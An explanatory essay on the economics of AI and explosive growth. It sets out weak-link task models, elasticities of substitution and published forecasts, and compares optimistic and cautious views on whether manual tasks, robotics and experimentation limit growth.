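# Will physical bottlenecks prevent explosive economic growth from AI?

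## The two positions and the growth theory they share

Economic growth is the yearly percentage increase in an economy's output of goods and services. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could lift the growth of world output above 30% a year, which they call explosive growth. Many economists expect growth to stay near today's 2 to 3%, largely because production needs manual labour, machines, energy and minerals as well as thinking, and research also needs time to run experiments. These inputs, which AI thinking does not supply, are physical bottlenecks.

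An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years and is 22% larger after a decade. At 30% a year, it doubles in a little over two and a half years and is almost fourteen times its starting size after a decade.

### Who expects what

The case for continuity starts from the historical record. Electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived within those 150 years, yet the long-run growth rate stayed the same. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, treats the record as a strong reason to expect little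 change in total growth for some time.

Jones's own position lies between the two camps. He considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. A weak link is an essential task whose low output holds down total output.

The other side looks at a longer record. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, notes that annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Extending that trend gives 30% within a few decades. Davidson did not rely on the trend alone, and judged explosive growth by 2100 to be plausible but far from certain. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) makes a stronger forecast, of annual growth of at least 30% by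 2040.

Most published forecasts are close to the historical trend. Cunningham (2025) tabulated fourteen of them in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, and twelve put AI's addition to annual growth below three percentage points. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, found that the median respondent in every group expects US growth of 2.5% a year. The two outliers in Cunningham's table are forecasts of about 18%, from the economists Korinek and Suh, and 30%, from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI. In both, machines take over every task within a few decades, so the fourteen figures do not all describe the same future. A model's output is also not always its builder's forecast. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

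### Production, returns and substitution

Both camps use the same few concepts. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year for final use. Economists adjust it for inflation when they measure growth. Gross world product is the same total for the whole world. A production function relates an economy's output to its inputs, mainly labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment).

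Take an economy that makes only bread. It has 100 bakers and 100 ovens, and it bakes 100 wagonloads a year. Let its production function be

output = A × √(ovens × bakers),

with A equal to 1 at the start. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the economy gets per unit of combined labour and capital. A better recipe raises A.

If the economy doubles both its ovens and its bakers, it bakes 200 wagonloads. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Davidson gives the usual reason for expecting it, which is that one could double output by building a copy of every factory and staffing it with the same number of people. Nobody would have to reinvent the recipe, because any number of bakeries can use it at once. If the recipe also improves, so that A doubles too, output rises to 400 wagonloads, four times the original, although each input only doubled. Economists call this increasing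 returns, and nearly every argument for explosive growth depends on it or on a closely related effect.

An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Ovens are accumulable because the economy can trade bread for more ovens. Human workers, such as bakers, are not accumulable, at least in rich countries today, because higher output no longer leads to more people.

If the number of ovens grows but the number of bakers doesn't, the effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Formally, σ is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. The formula above has σ equal to 1. The table shows how many wagonloads 100 bakers produce under other values of σ, using production functions that all start from 100 wagonloads.

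| σ between ovens and bakers | 100 ovens | 400 ovens | Ovens without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one baker per oven, always) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | no ceiling |
| Infinite (an oven can replace a baker) | 100 | 250 | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output no matter how plentiful the other becomes. Its cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it, also rises. With σ at 0.5, the bakers' share climbs from 50% to 80% as the number of ovens grows from 100 to 400. σ also applies to tasks, such as kneading and delivery. A task becomes a weak link when σ between tasks is below 1 and that task falls behind the others.

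Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in today's economy are below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). Trammell and Korinek take the elasticity to be no greater than 1 in their survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025).

### Why growth is slow while human labour is fixed

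Suppose the bread economy spends a fifth of its output on new ovens, which cost one wagonload each, and a tenth of its ovens wear out every year. With 100 ovens, it bakes 100 wagonloads, buys 20 ovens and loses 10, so it grows. But because the number of bakers is fixed, each added oven raises output by less than the one before. At 400 ovens, the economy bakes 200 wagonloads, buys 40 ovens and loses 40, so growth stops. With a higher saving rate, the economy would grow larger, but its growth would still stop.

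Only better technology restarts growth. According to Trammell and Korinek, output per person in rich countries has grown by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution because each worker has become about 2% more effective each year and capital has grown in step.

Technology could in principle advance faster if more people worked on it, but new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Economists measure the net effect by the returns to research, meaning how much technology improves when research effort rises. Trammell and Korinek rely on an estimate of about one third by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. This estimate implies that doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by about a quarter. Constant growth then requires the number of researchers to keep growing, which in the long run requires a growing population. Theorists call such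 models semi-endogenous. Davidson puts the probability that they explain the steady growth of the past century at about 75%.

They also offer an explanation of the earlier acceleration in growth. Before about 1880, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Rising output could therefore increase labour as well as capital and technology. Then came the demographic transition, in which families in the richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose. Higher output still made people richer but no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating at roughly the time the theory predicts.

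The ancient data behind this story are poor. Davidson reports striking support from the economist Michael Kremer, who studied five regions that had been cut off from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, found that his own model of this feedback failed to predict how fast growth rose around the Industrial Revolution. That failure would be expected if a single structural change, rather than a smooth feedback, caused much of the rise. On that reading, the long acceleration is weaker evidence that AI would make growth accelerate again.

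### What changes when machines replace labour

Full automation means that machines can do every task needed for production, including the making of more machines. In the bread economy robots now knead, bake and build ovens, and no fixed stock of bakers holds the ovens back. Twice as many machines bake twice as much bread, at any scale. The production function shrinks to

Y = AK,

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and A, in this setting, is the output that a machine yields in a year, counted in machines. Growth no longer stops. If the economy reinvests a share s of output and a fraction d of its machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate s × A − d for as long as the resources last.

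Growth may still be slow. With a saving rate of a fifth and a tenth of machines wearing out each year, growth is zero if a machine yields half its own cost in a year. If it yields its full cost, the economy grows by 10% a year, and if it yields twice its cost, by 30%. Full automation removes the ceiling, and the speed then depends on how quickly machines can reproduce themselves. The natural upper bound is the rate at which an automated economy would grow if it reinvested everything, called the maximum self-reproduction rate or the von Neumann growth rate. If a machine yields half its cost in a year, that bound is 40%, compared with zero growth when only a fifth of output is saved. High-end estimates have a fully automated industry doubling in about a year.

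Trammell and Korinek find that the acceleration is robust across the models they survey, provided that capital becomes a close enough substitute for labour in production (σ above 1 between the two). Natural resources weaken this result less than one might expect, because they currently account for under 5% of income. If that share stays at 5%, the automated economy's steady growth rate is TFP growth divided by 0.05, or twenty times TFP growth. Today capital's share is about a third, so the same formula divides by the remaining two-thirds and gives only 1.5 times TFP growth. With TFP growth of 1% a year, the automated economy would grow 20% a year, which would be transformative but below the 30% threshold. Holding the resource share constant means assuming that σ between resources and other inputs equals 1. If σ is lower, the resource share rises as machines multiply, and resources eventually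 constrain output.

The effect on growth is less certain if AI automates research while production still needs people. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with returns to research of one third, long-run technology growth would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Before settling at that rate, technology would advance faster for a time as more computing capacity went into research, and this might produce the machines that automate production. Trammell and Korinek also mention fields with much higher measured returns, including semiconductors and AI software, where advances could speed up further research even without robots.

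### Three drivers and a cautious verdict

Erdil and Besiroglu used this theory to build cases for and against explosive growth, which they define as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its previous maximum. Comparing output with its previous maximum excludes recoveries from a disaster. They identify three drivers in the case for explosive growth.

Increasing returns are the most general of them. Let output be A × K^β, where β measures how output responds to machines alone. Suppose output doubles and the economy uses the gain to double both its machines and its research. The additional machines multiply output by 2^β, and the additional research eventually multiplies it by about 2^0.32, on Bloom's estimate. Together they more than double output if β + 0.32 exceeds 1, which requires a β above 0.68, and each round of growth then comes faster than the one before. The argument from copying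 factories suggests a β of 1. Land and other things that nobody can copy could lower it somewhat, and growth would still accelerate.

Another driver is the number of digital workers, which can raise growth without any technical progress. Erdil and Besiroglu treat AI workers as a stock that investment can enlarge. They find that growth exceeds 30% if the hardware and electricity for one human-equivalent worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They estimate this cost at about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a best guess of 10^15 operations per second for the human brain. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is within the normal range for rich countries.

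Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the calculation is fragile. If the brain needs ten times as much computation, the cost reaches $150,000 and the required saving rate rises to 100%. More important for the dispute over physical bottlenecks, the $15,000 covers only computation, not a robot to do physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at around $100,000 each. If every digital worker needed one at that price, the economy would have to save more than 80% of its output. Falling prices would ease both problems, and many digital workers would need no robot, but the result still depends heavily on the assumption that office work and physical work cost the same to automate.

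The remaining driver is a one-time jump in output as automation spreads. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a fraction f of tasks stays manual, that output on all the others becomes practically unlimited, and that people move into the manual tasks. If a tenth of tasks stay manual and σ is 0.5, total output rises a hundredfold. Whether this counts as explosive depends on how long the rise takes, since growth averages 58% a year over ten years but about 17% over thirty. Practically unlimited output is also a strong assumption. If AI brings only nine times the present input to each automated task, total output can rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu regard this as the weakest of their three arguments.

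They then assess nine objections, from regulation and scarce land to flawed statistics and a preference for human-made goods, and rate each one as unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth. They use the core of the theory to answer the argument that past technologies did not accelerate growth. Electricity and computers gave workers better tools but left labour as the one major input that investment could not increase. AI that replaces workers would remove that exception, so they think the steady growth rate of the past 150 years is weak evidence of what such AI would do.

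Each of the nine obstacles is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but together they can add up. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth by the end of the century "about as likely as not" given near-complete automation. They call a probability below 20% unreasonably low, but they also think high confidence is unwarranted because the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. These probabilities are judgements, not results of a formula in the review. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson's comparable figure was 30%, so neither of the two best-known defences of the idea puts its probability above about even.

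### A forecast of limited automation

The most quoted low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), which first circulated in 2024. It covers how much the AI of that time would add to productivity within ten years, not whether physical bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth. Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, which holds that the gain for the whole economy equals the average cost saving on the affected tasks multiplied by their share of the economy.

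In the inputs Cunningham lists, AI could affect about 20% of US tasks, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating these tasks would cut their labour costs by an average of 27%. Because labour is only part of the cost of a task, the overall saving is smaller, and total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 0.66% over the ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives a GDP gain of 1.1 to 1.6% over the same period.

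The inputs date from 2023 and 2024, and the result depends heavily on them. Economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. But the formula can't test for explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI affected every task in the economy at the cost saving Acemoglu assumes, the gain would be only about 14% over the decade. The formula counts cheaper ways of doing existing work, but it leaves out machines that build more machines and a workforce that investment can enlarge. Its forecast for limited automation may prove too low or about right, but either way it can't be used to predict the effects of full automation.

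### Fast growth and accelerating growth

Writers on both sides use "explosive" for two different things. Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu use it to mean growth of more than 30% a year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use "growth explosion" to mean that income becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth is accelerating if its rate keeps rising, at whatever level. An automated economy with a constant A can grow by 30% every year without accelerating. In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, growth accelerates for decades but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

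Trammell and Korinek distinguish between forms of accelerating growth. If machines become more productive by a steady 1% a year, the growth rate of a Y = AK economy also rises by about 1% a year, so it would take about 70 years to go from 30% to 60%. Hyperbolic growth accelerates much faster. It occurs when research and production reinforce each other so strongly that each doubling of output takes less time than the last. If successive doublings took 20 years, then 10, then 5, and so on, infinitely many would fit into 40 years. No real economy can do this, so the model no longer applies at that point.

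Physical limits therefore rule out endless acceleration, but they still allow explosive growth for a short period. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people could build on about a hundred times as much land as they do now and use about a thousand times as much energy. At 30% growth a year, a hundredfold expansion takes less than eighteen years.

### Where the disagreement lies

With so much theory in common, the two camps differ mainly over three quantities: substitution, robotics and experimentation.

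Substitution is the value of σ between the tasks that machines take over and those that remain with people. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divergence largely to substitution, since economists treat weak links as a serious constraint on growth. Robotics determines how many tasks remain with people and how much a machine yields once machines make machines. Erdil and Besiroglu list the price of robots with adequate motor control among the questions that could change their minds. Experimentation determines how much additional researchers, human or artificial, can speed up technical progress. In one of the models that Trammell and Korinek survey, if experiments have to be done one after another, technical progress has a maximum speed that adding automated researchers cannot raise.

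## How tasks that stay manual limit total output

How easily one task can substitute for another matters most if AI becomes extremely good at some of the economy's work and people still do the rest. The best-known illustration of this problem comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 named a theory of production after the O-ring, a rubber seal. Brittle O-rings destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and better engines would not have saved it. Conversable Economist applies the idea to AI, arguing that total growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on what else holds production back. In a smaller example from Jones, a computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert.

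### Why unlimited output of one task leaves the total finite

Suppose the bread economy spends half its money on baking and half on delivery, and σ between the two tasks is 0.5. If we measure everything relative to its starting level, total output follows

1 / output = 0.5 / baking + 0.5 / delivery.

Total output, relative to its starting level, is 1 divided by the sum of a baking term and a delivery term, which both start at 0.5. The terms add up like the travel times for the two halves of a journey. If baking rises tenfold, its term shrinks to 0.05 and total output rises to 1.8 times its starting level. If baking rises a thousandfold, total output rises to just under 2 times its starting level. Even unlimited baking would leave the delivery term at 0.5, so total output can never more than double.

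Jones and Tonetti use the same structure for a whole economy. Let s be the share of total cost that goes to the tasks AI takes over, and let p stand for (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive whenever σ is below 1. Then

output = [s × (automated tasks)^(−p) + (1 − s) × (other tasks)^(−p)]^(−1/p).

The cost shares serve as weights because, under perfect competition, the amount that firms pay for a task reflects what it adds to output. Now let AI make the automated tasks infinitely productive. A huge number raised to a negative power is practically zero, so the automated term vanishes. If the other tasks stay at their starting level of 1, the new output divided by the old is

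gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

When s is small, the percentage gain is roughly s multiplied by σ/(1 − σ), so at σ = 0.5 it is about equal to the cost share. At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears, and infinite output of even one minor task would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti think this implausible result shows why it is natural to assume σ is below 1.

An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Aghion, Jones and Jones, shows that when σ is below 1, automating only some tasks cannot make income infinite at a finite date, because scarce human labour limits total output. When σ equals 1, this can happen while people still do some of the work, provided that machines do enough of it in both production and research.

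Tasks done by machines can also be weak links. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly. Carnot's theorem, a law of thermodynamics, limits how much of a fuel's heat any plant can turn into power. If a superintelligent AI made most tasks infinitely productive but could barely improve the rest, the rest would determine output. But an economy can relieve a shortage of electricity by building more power plants, while it can't build people to relieve a shortage of electricians. Aghion and colleagues accept that if machines could do all the remaining tasks cheaply, the economy might still reach the self-reproducing growth of the Y = AK model.

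### What infinite software and infinite thinking would add

Jones and Tonetti first apply their formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. Infinite productivity in everything software does would raise GDP by 0.9% if σ is 0.3, by 2% if it is 0.5, and by 6% if it is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti's larger case covers all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they suppose that AI automates the work that earns half of that share, so s is one third. The gain is 19% at σ = 0.3 (they print 18%), 50% at σ = 0.5 and almost 240% at σ = 0.75. Conversable Economist also gives 19% but describes cognitive labour as half of all economic inputs. If s were one half, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 35%.

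The small gain does not depend on assuming infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive tasks would raise GDP by 14%, about three-quarters of the maximum. Even a vastly more capable AI would add little beyond that if the other two-thirds of the economy did not grow.

### Where the displaced workers go

The rest of the economy probably would not stand still. Jones and Tonetti derive the formula "assuming no other changes", so an accountant whose work AI takes over produces nothing further, rather than becoming a nurse or an electrician. This may be fair for the first year or two, but it is hard to defend over decades, because extra workers would be most valuable in the tasks that still need humans. Jones and Tonetti present the formula as a warm-up exercise, and workers do move between tasks in their full growth simulations. Workers also move in the model by Aghion and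 colleagues, where they spread evenly over the tasks that machines cannot do, so automation concentrates the same number of workers on fewer and fewer tasks.

Moving displaced workers to the remaining tasks raises output most when few tasks remain. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which AI takes over 95% of tasks with infinite productivity. Their formula gives a gain of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. Now suppose that all tasks are identical, that people did all of them at the start, and that everyone whom AI displaces moves to the remaining 5%. Each remaining task then has 20 times as many workers and produces 20 times as much, so total output rises about 72-fold (3.6 × 20). In general, moving the workers multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − s), where s is the automated share. This changes the exponent from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ).

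This 72-fold figure is a new calculation that Jones and Tonetti do not publish. It combines their production function with the assumption behind Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold jump, that workers can move freely. The table compares the two assumptions, giving output as a multiple of its starting level.

| σ between tasks | AI does all cognitive work, workers stay put | AI does all cognitive work, workers move | AI does 95% of tasks, workers stay put | AI does 95% of tasks, workers move |
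|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.48 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 8,000 | 160,000 |

The columns for cognitive work treat today's economy as three equal parts: cognitive labour, manual labour and machines. If all cognitive workers take up manual work, and their pay is a fair measure of what they can do there, manual labour doubles. At σ = 0.3, the gain rises only from 19% to 48%, because the tasks that existing machines perform now limit output. If the economy also doubles its machines, output reaches 2.4 times its starting level. Whether abundant cognitive labour produces a large gain therefore depends partly on how fast the economy can add physical equipment.

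The 20-fold gain at σ = 0 matches a claim in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that a few tasks left to people would make little difference because workers freed from all the others could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Binder does not name a value of σ, but the model gives exactly 20-fold when tasks combine in fixed proportions and none can replace another. Any higher σ gives a larger gain.

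Binder's 20-fold figure is higher than Jones and Tonetti's 3.6 because the displaced workers move, not because Binder is more optimistic about substitution. The σ implicit in Binder's figure is lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, and would give no gain if workers stayed in place.

Free movement is a strong assumption. It requires that retraining costs nothing and takes no time, that a former accountant is as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them, and that everyone keeps working the same hours in a much richer society. The new workers would also need tools and buildings. But even if only one displaced worker in ten switched, each remaining task would have 2.9 times as many workers, and at σ = 0.3 total output would rise about tenfold. If half switched, it would rise 38-fold.

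How hard it is for workers to move to the tasks that stay manual depends on how automation is spread across jobs. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that AI may affect a few tasks heavily in one occupation and every task slightly in another, even when their average exposure is the same. A teacher who no longer marks essays can spend the time with pupils without retraining, but a translator whose entire occupation disappears has to learn a new one. The same essay suggests that tasks left to people can become more valuable as the tasks around them disappear, which would give workers a reason to move.

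Many of the last tasks may also be easy to learn. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks at which human labour is expensive. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and hard mathematics are easier to automate than walking, seeing and handling objects, which evolution made easy for people. If firms automate that kind of work last, most adults could do much of it. But Jones and Tonetti also expect people to keep rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classes and negotiating delicate business deals for several decades. A displaced programmer might need years to become good at any of these.

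Capital can also move to the tasks that limit output. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines become more productive at a task as they gather data on it. When σ is below 1, firms put more of their capital into the tasks with little data, where machines are least productive. This is another reason not to assume that the inputs to those tasks are fixed.

### A higher level of output or lasting growth

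A 72-fold rise is a change in the level of output, so the growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. Over 20 years, growth would average 24% a year, which is faster than any large economy has ever grown but below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Growth would average more than 30% only if the rise took about 16 years or less. With workers fixed in place, output would rise 3.6-fold, which over 20 years is 6.6% a year.

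Once the change is complete, growth slows sharply. Output on the automated tasks is already practically unlimited, so improving them further adds nothing. Output per person can then rise only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that pace at 0.5% a year. They chose the figure by introspection, to fit the slow improvement they infer from past data. After two decades of extraordinary growth, an economy could be far richer but growing more slowly than the United States is today.

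Growth continues only if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year, and so approaches full automation without reaching it. The economy grows steadily, at 2% a year in their example. In the long run, labour still earns about two-thirds of all income, even though the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero, because the tasks they still do are essential and expensive.

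By the same mathematics, if σ = 0.3, workers can move freely between tasks, and automated output is practically unlimited, each halving of the share of tasks done by humans multiplies output by about 2.7. Sustaining explosive growth of 30% a year would therefore require machines to take over roughly 17% of the remaining human tasks every year, however difficult those tasks had become.

Binder expects the last human tasks to be automatable before the machine economy runs short of workers, but gives no separate evidence for the timing. Coey offers a possible mechanism. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas real firms would have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey adds that people may do bottleneck tasks together with machines, so that better machines raise output there as well. In the model, a worker who does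 a task by hand gets no better at it when computers improve. Coey presents both points as possible extensions of the model and does not estimate how much they would speed up growth.

Some human tasks may also matter less than their share of GDP suggests. Binder accepts that people may always want human babysitters and singers, but points out that industry needs neither to make steel or robots. Tasks that stay manual because people prefer a human can limit the growth of total consumption without slowing the expansion of factories. But if factories cannot open without human electricians, the need for electricians could slow that expansion.

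### How low σ is

With workers fixed in place, automating 95% of tasks raises output 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 20-fold at σ = 0.5, so a modest error in σ has a large effect on the result. Jones and Tonetti infer σ between tasks from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a related quantity that economists have studied for decades.

In the task model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour must be higher than the elasticity between tasks, σ. When wages rise, firms can shift their spending between tasks and also move some tasks from workers to machines. The second response makes capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks are. Estimates for capital and labour are therefore an upper bound for σ. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 because most of those estimates are around 0.3 or somewhat higher. They add that computers' falling share of income since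 2000 also fits a σ below 1.

Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, estimated the capital–labour elasticity from data on 61 US private-sector industries between 1987 and 2021. The two best-fitting versions of the model gave 0.43 and 0.47. Young also summarises two large reviews of earlier work. One, by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, and three-quarters of those estimates are below 1. The other covers 77 studies of the United States and gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite.

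Summaries of Gechert's review disagree on the value of σ between capital and labour. Young reports that the review's estimates centre on about 0.5 after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. Jones and Tonetti cite the same review for a mean of 0.3. If 0.5 is the better figure, σ between tasks could still be 0.3, but the review would provide only an upper limit of 0.5 for it.

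Estimates of σ are uncertain because its effects are hard to separate from those of technical change. In Young's data, capital per worker grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2021, while wages grew by 0.9% a year relative to the cost of using capital. If technical change favoured neither input, σ was about 1.9, meaning that firms added about 1.9% more capital per worker for each 1% rise in relative wages. But a σ of 0.5 fits the same data if labour's measured productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's. Economists proved in the 1970s that data on prices and quantities cannot separate σ from technical change without a further assumption. Young assumes that shocks to the productivity of capital, labour and purchased inputs are unrelated, and calls this assumption heroic. When Young forced σ above 1, the models fitted the data less well.

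An elasticity below 1 implies that the measured productivity of US capital fell by about 1% a year, even as machines visibly improved. This odd result supports the task model, which can explain it. Young and Aghion et al. both explain that when automation spreads existing machines over more tasks, each task gets less capital, which looks like falling productivity if the elasticity is below 1.

None of this evidence comes from changes on the scale that AI might bring. The estimates describe how firms responded when relative wages rose by a percent or so a year, and the weak-link formula applies the same σ to tasks whose output grows without limit. An extreme shortage might lead firms to redesign a product so that it no longer needs the scarce task, for example by wiring buildings in an automated factory instead of on site. Alternatively, some tasks might turn out to have no substitute. The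 existing data provide little evidence about which is more likely.

### Whether past estimates apply to machines that imitate workers

Most of the capital in these estimates is buildings, vehicles and machinery, which usually need people to operate them. An AI system that does a worker's whole job is a different kind of capital, and there is some evidence that the kind of capital matters. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* separated information technology and intellectual property from traditional capital, using data from nine European countries between 1996 and 2020. Traditional capital complemented labour, as in the older estimates, but information technology and intellectual property together substituted for labour, with an elasticity above 1 that rose until 2008 and then fell.

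An elasticity above 1 is still far from perfect substitution. The model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) can reproduce the results of earlier models in which automation capital can replace labour without limit, but only with an elasticity far above existing estimates for labour and automation. Past data therefore give little support for treating today's automation as a full replacement for workers.

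Separating substitution within a task from substitution between tasks clarifies the dispute. Jones and Tonetti assume that a machine can replace a worker perfectly within a task once it is good enough. A robot that nurses as well as a person would be a perfect substitute for a nurse, but it would not make software a better substitute for nursing. AI that imitates workers could therefore push the elasticity between capital and labour far above its historical range while σ between tasks stayed at 0.3. If machines could do every task, output would no longer depend on the number of people, even with a low σ, because the economy could expand each task by building more machines. The low σ would still limit output if people had to do some of the tasks.

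Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* argues that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is likely to be high, at least between tasks that can be done remotely and those that cannot. It estimates that about a third of tasks can be done remotely, and it infers substitutability from the pandemic, when employers suddenly moved a lot of work online. Fully automating remote work doubles the economy in the paper's most conservative scenario and raises output more than tenfold in the scenario its author considers more likely.

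The conservative estimate is close to the weak-link model's result for cognitive work at σ = 0.5 once workers move. The larger estimate requires a much higher σ, and the pandemic is weak evidence for that. The success of video meetings shows that more work can be done remotely than employers had thought, so s may be larger. But a video meeting is still the same task done in another place, so its success doesn't show that an abundance of meetings, reports and software could make up for a shortage of nursing, construction or repairs.

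## What past automation implies for future growth

How much weak links slow growth depends on how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast this has happened in the United States since 1950 and projected it forward. They have revised their numbers with each draft. Unless dated otherwise, the figures below come from the draft of 29 March 2026, which they still label preliminary.

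Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed all the great inventions of the past 150 years just to sustain its steady 2% growth. The historical half of Jones and Tonetti's work supports this interpretation, which implies that growth would have slowed without continual automation.

### Counting the tasks that machines do

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it from the literature on each industry. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or 150 essential tasks, such as painting cars or attaching tyres. Each task had to be one that people could in principle do and that production required in 1950 as well as today. The tool then rated how automated each task was, from 0 to 100%, at ten-year intervals. The automated share is the unweighted average of these ratings.

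For US private business as a whole, the automated share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year. Jones and Tonetti call this the automation rate, meaning the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The rate ranges from 1.6% in retail to 4.2% in the computer industry.

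Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic, and in their January draft they described it as the key weak link in their results. In the instructions they print for the car industry, they ask ChatGPT to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, which looks like a leftover from the agriculture version. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The slides for a January talk, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), list Google's Gemini as a check on ChatGPT, but two AI models trained on similar texts could easily make the same mistakes.

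### How much past growth depended on automation

The accounting relies on Jones and Tonetti's assumption, drawn from Moravec's paradox, that firms first automate the tasks at which human labour is expensive. More precisely, they assume that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour, on average, as the typical task people still do.

The assumption matters because automation lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises measured labour productivity even if nobody gets better at any task. In private business, measured labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, this concentration contributed at least 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points a year. Everything else, including workers' improvement at their tasks, would then have reduced growth by at least 0.1 percentage points a year.

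Jones and Tonetti then split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's cost share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

The baseline is the −0.1% annual productivity growth just derived for people. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The low figure for people is less odd than it looks, because official TFP statistics exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti guess that today's graduate would be only slightly better than a 1950 graduate at inverting a matrix without a computer.

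In this accounting, automating a task does not itself raise productivity. A bakery replaces a baker with a kneading machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing on the day of the switch. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the baker hardly does. If the machine's productivity grows 3.6% a year faster than the baker's, it gains 42% on the baker in ten years. Whether automation caused that gain depends on the definition, and under one reasonable definition its contribution is zero.

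Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had improved exactly as they did, but firms could use them only for the third of tasks that machines already performed in 1950. Those tasks would have become very cheap, and since σ is below 1, the economy would have spent an ever smaller share of its money on them. Capital's share of income would have fallen to practically zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42%, and further improvements in machines would have hardly mattered. At least 87% of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared, with TFP rising by about 12% over the 73 years instead of 140%.

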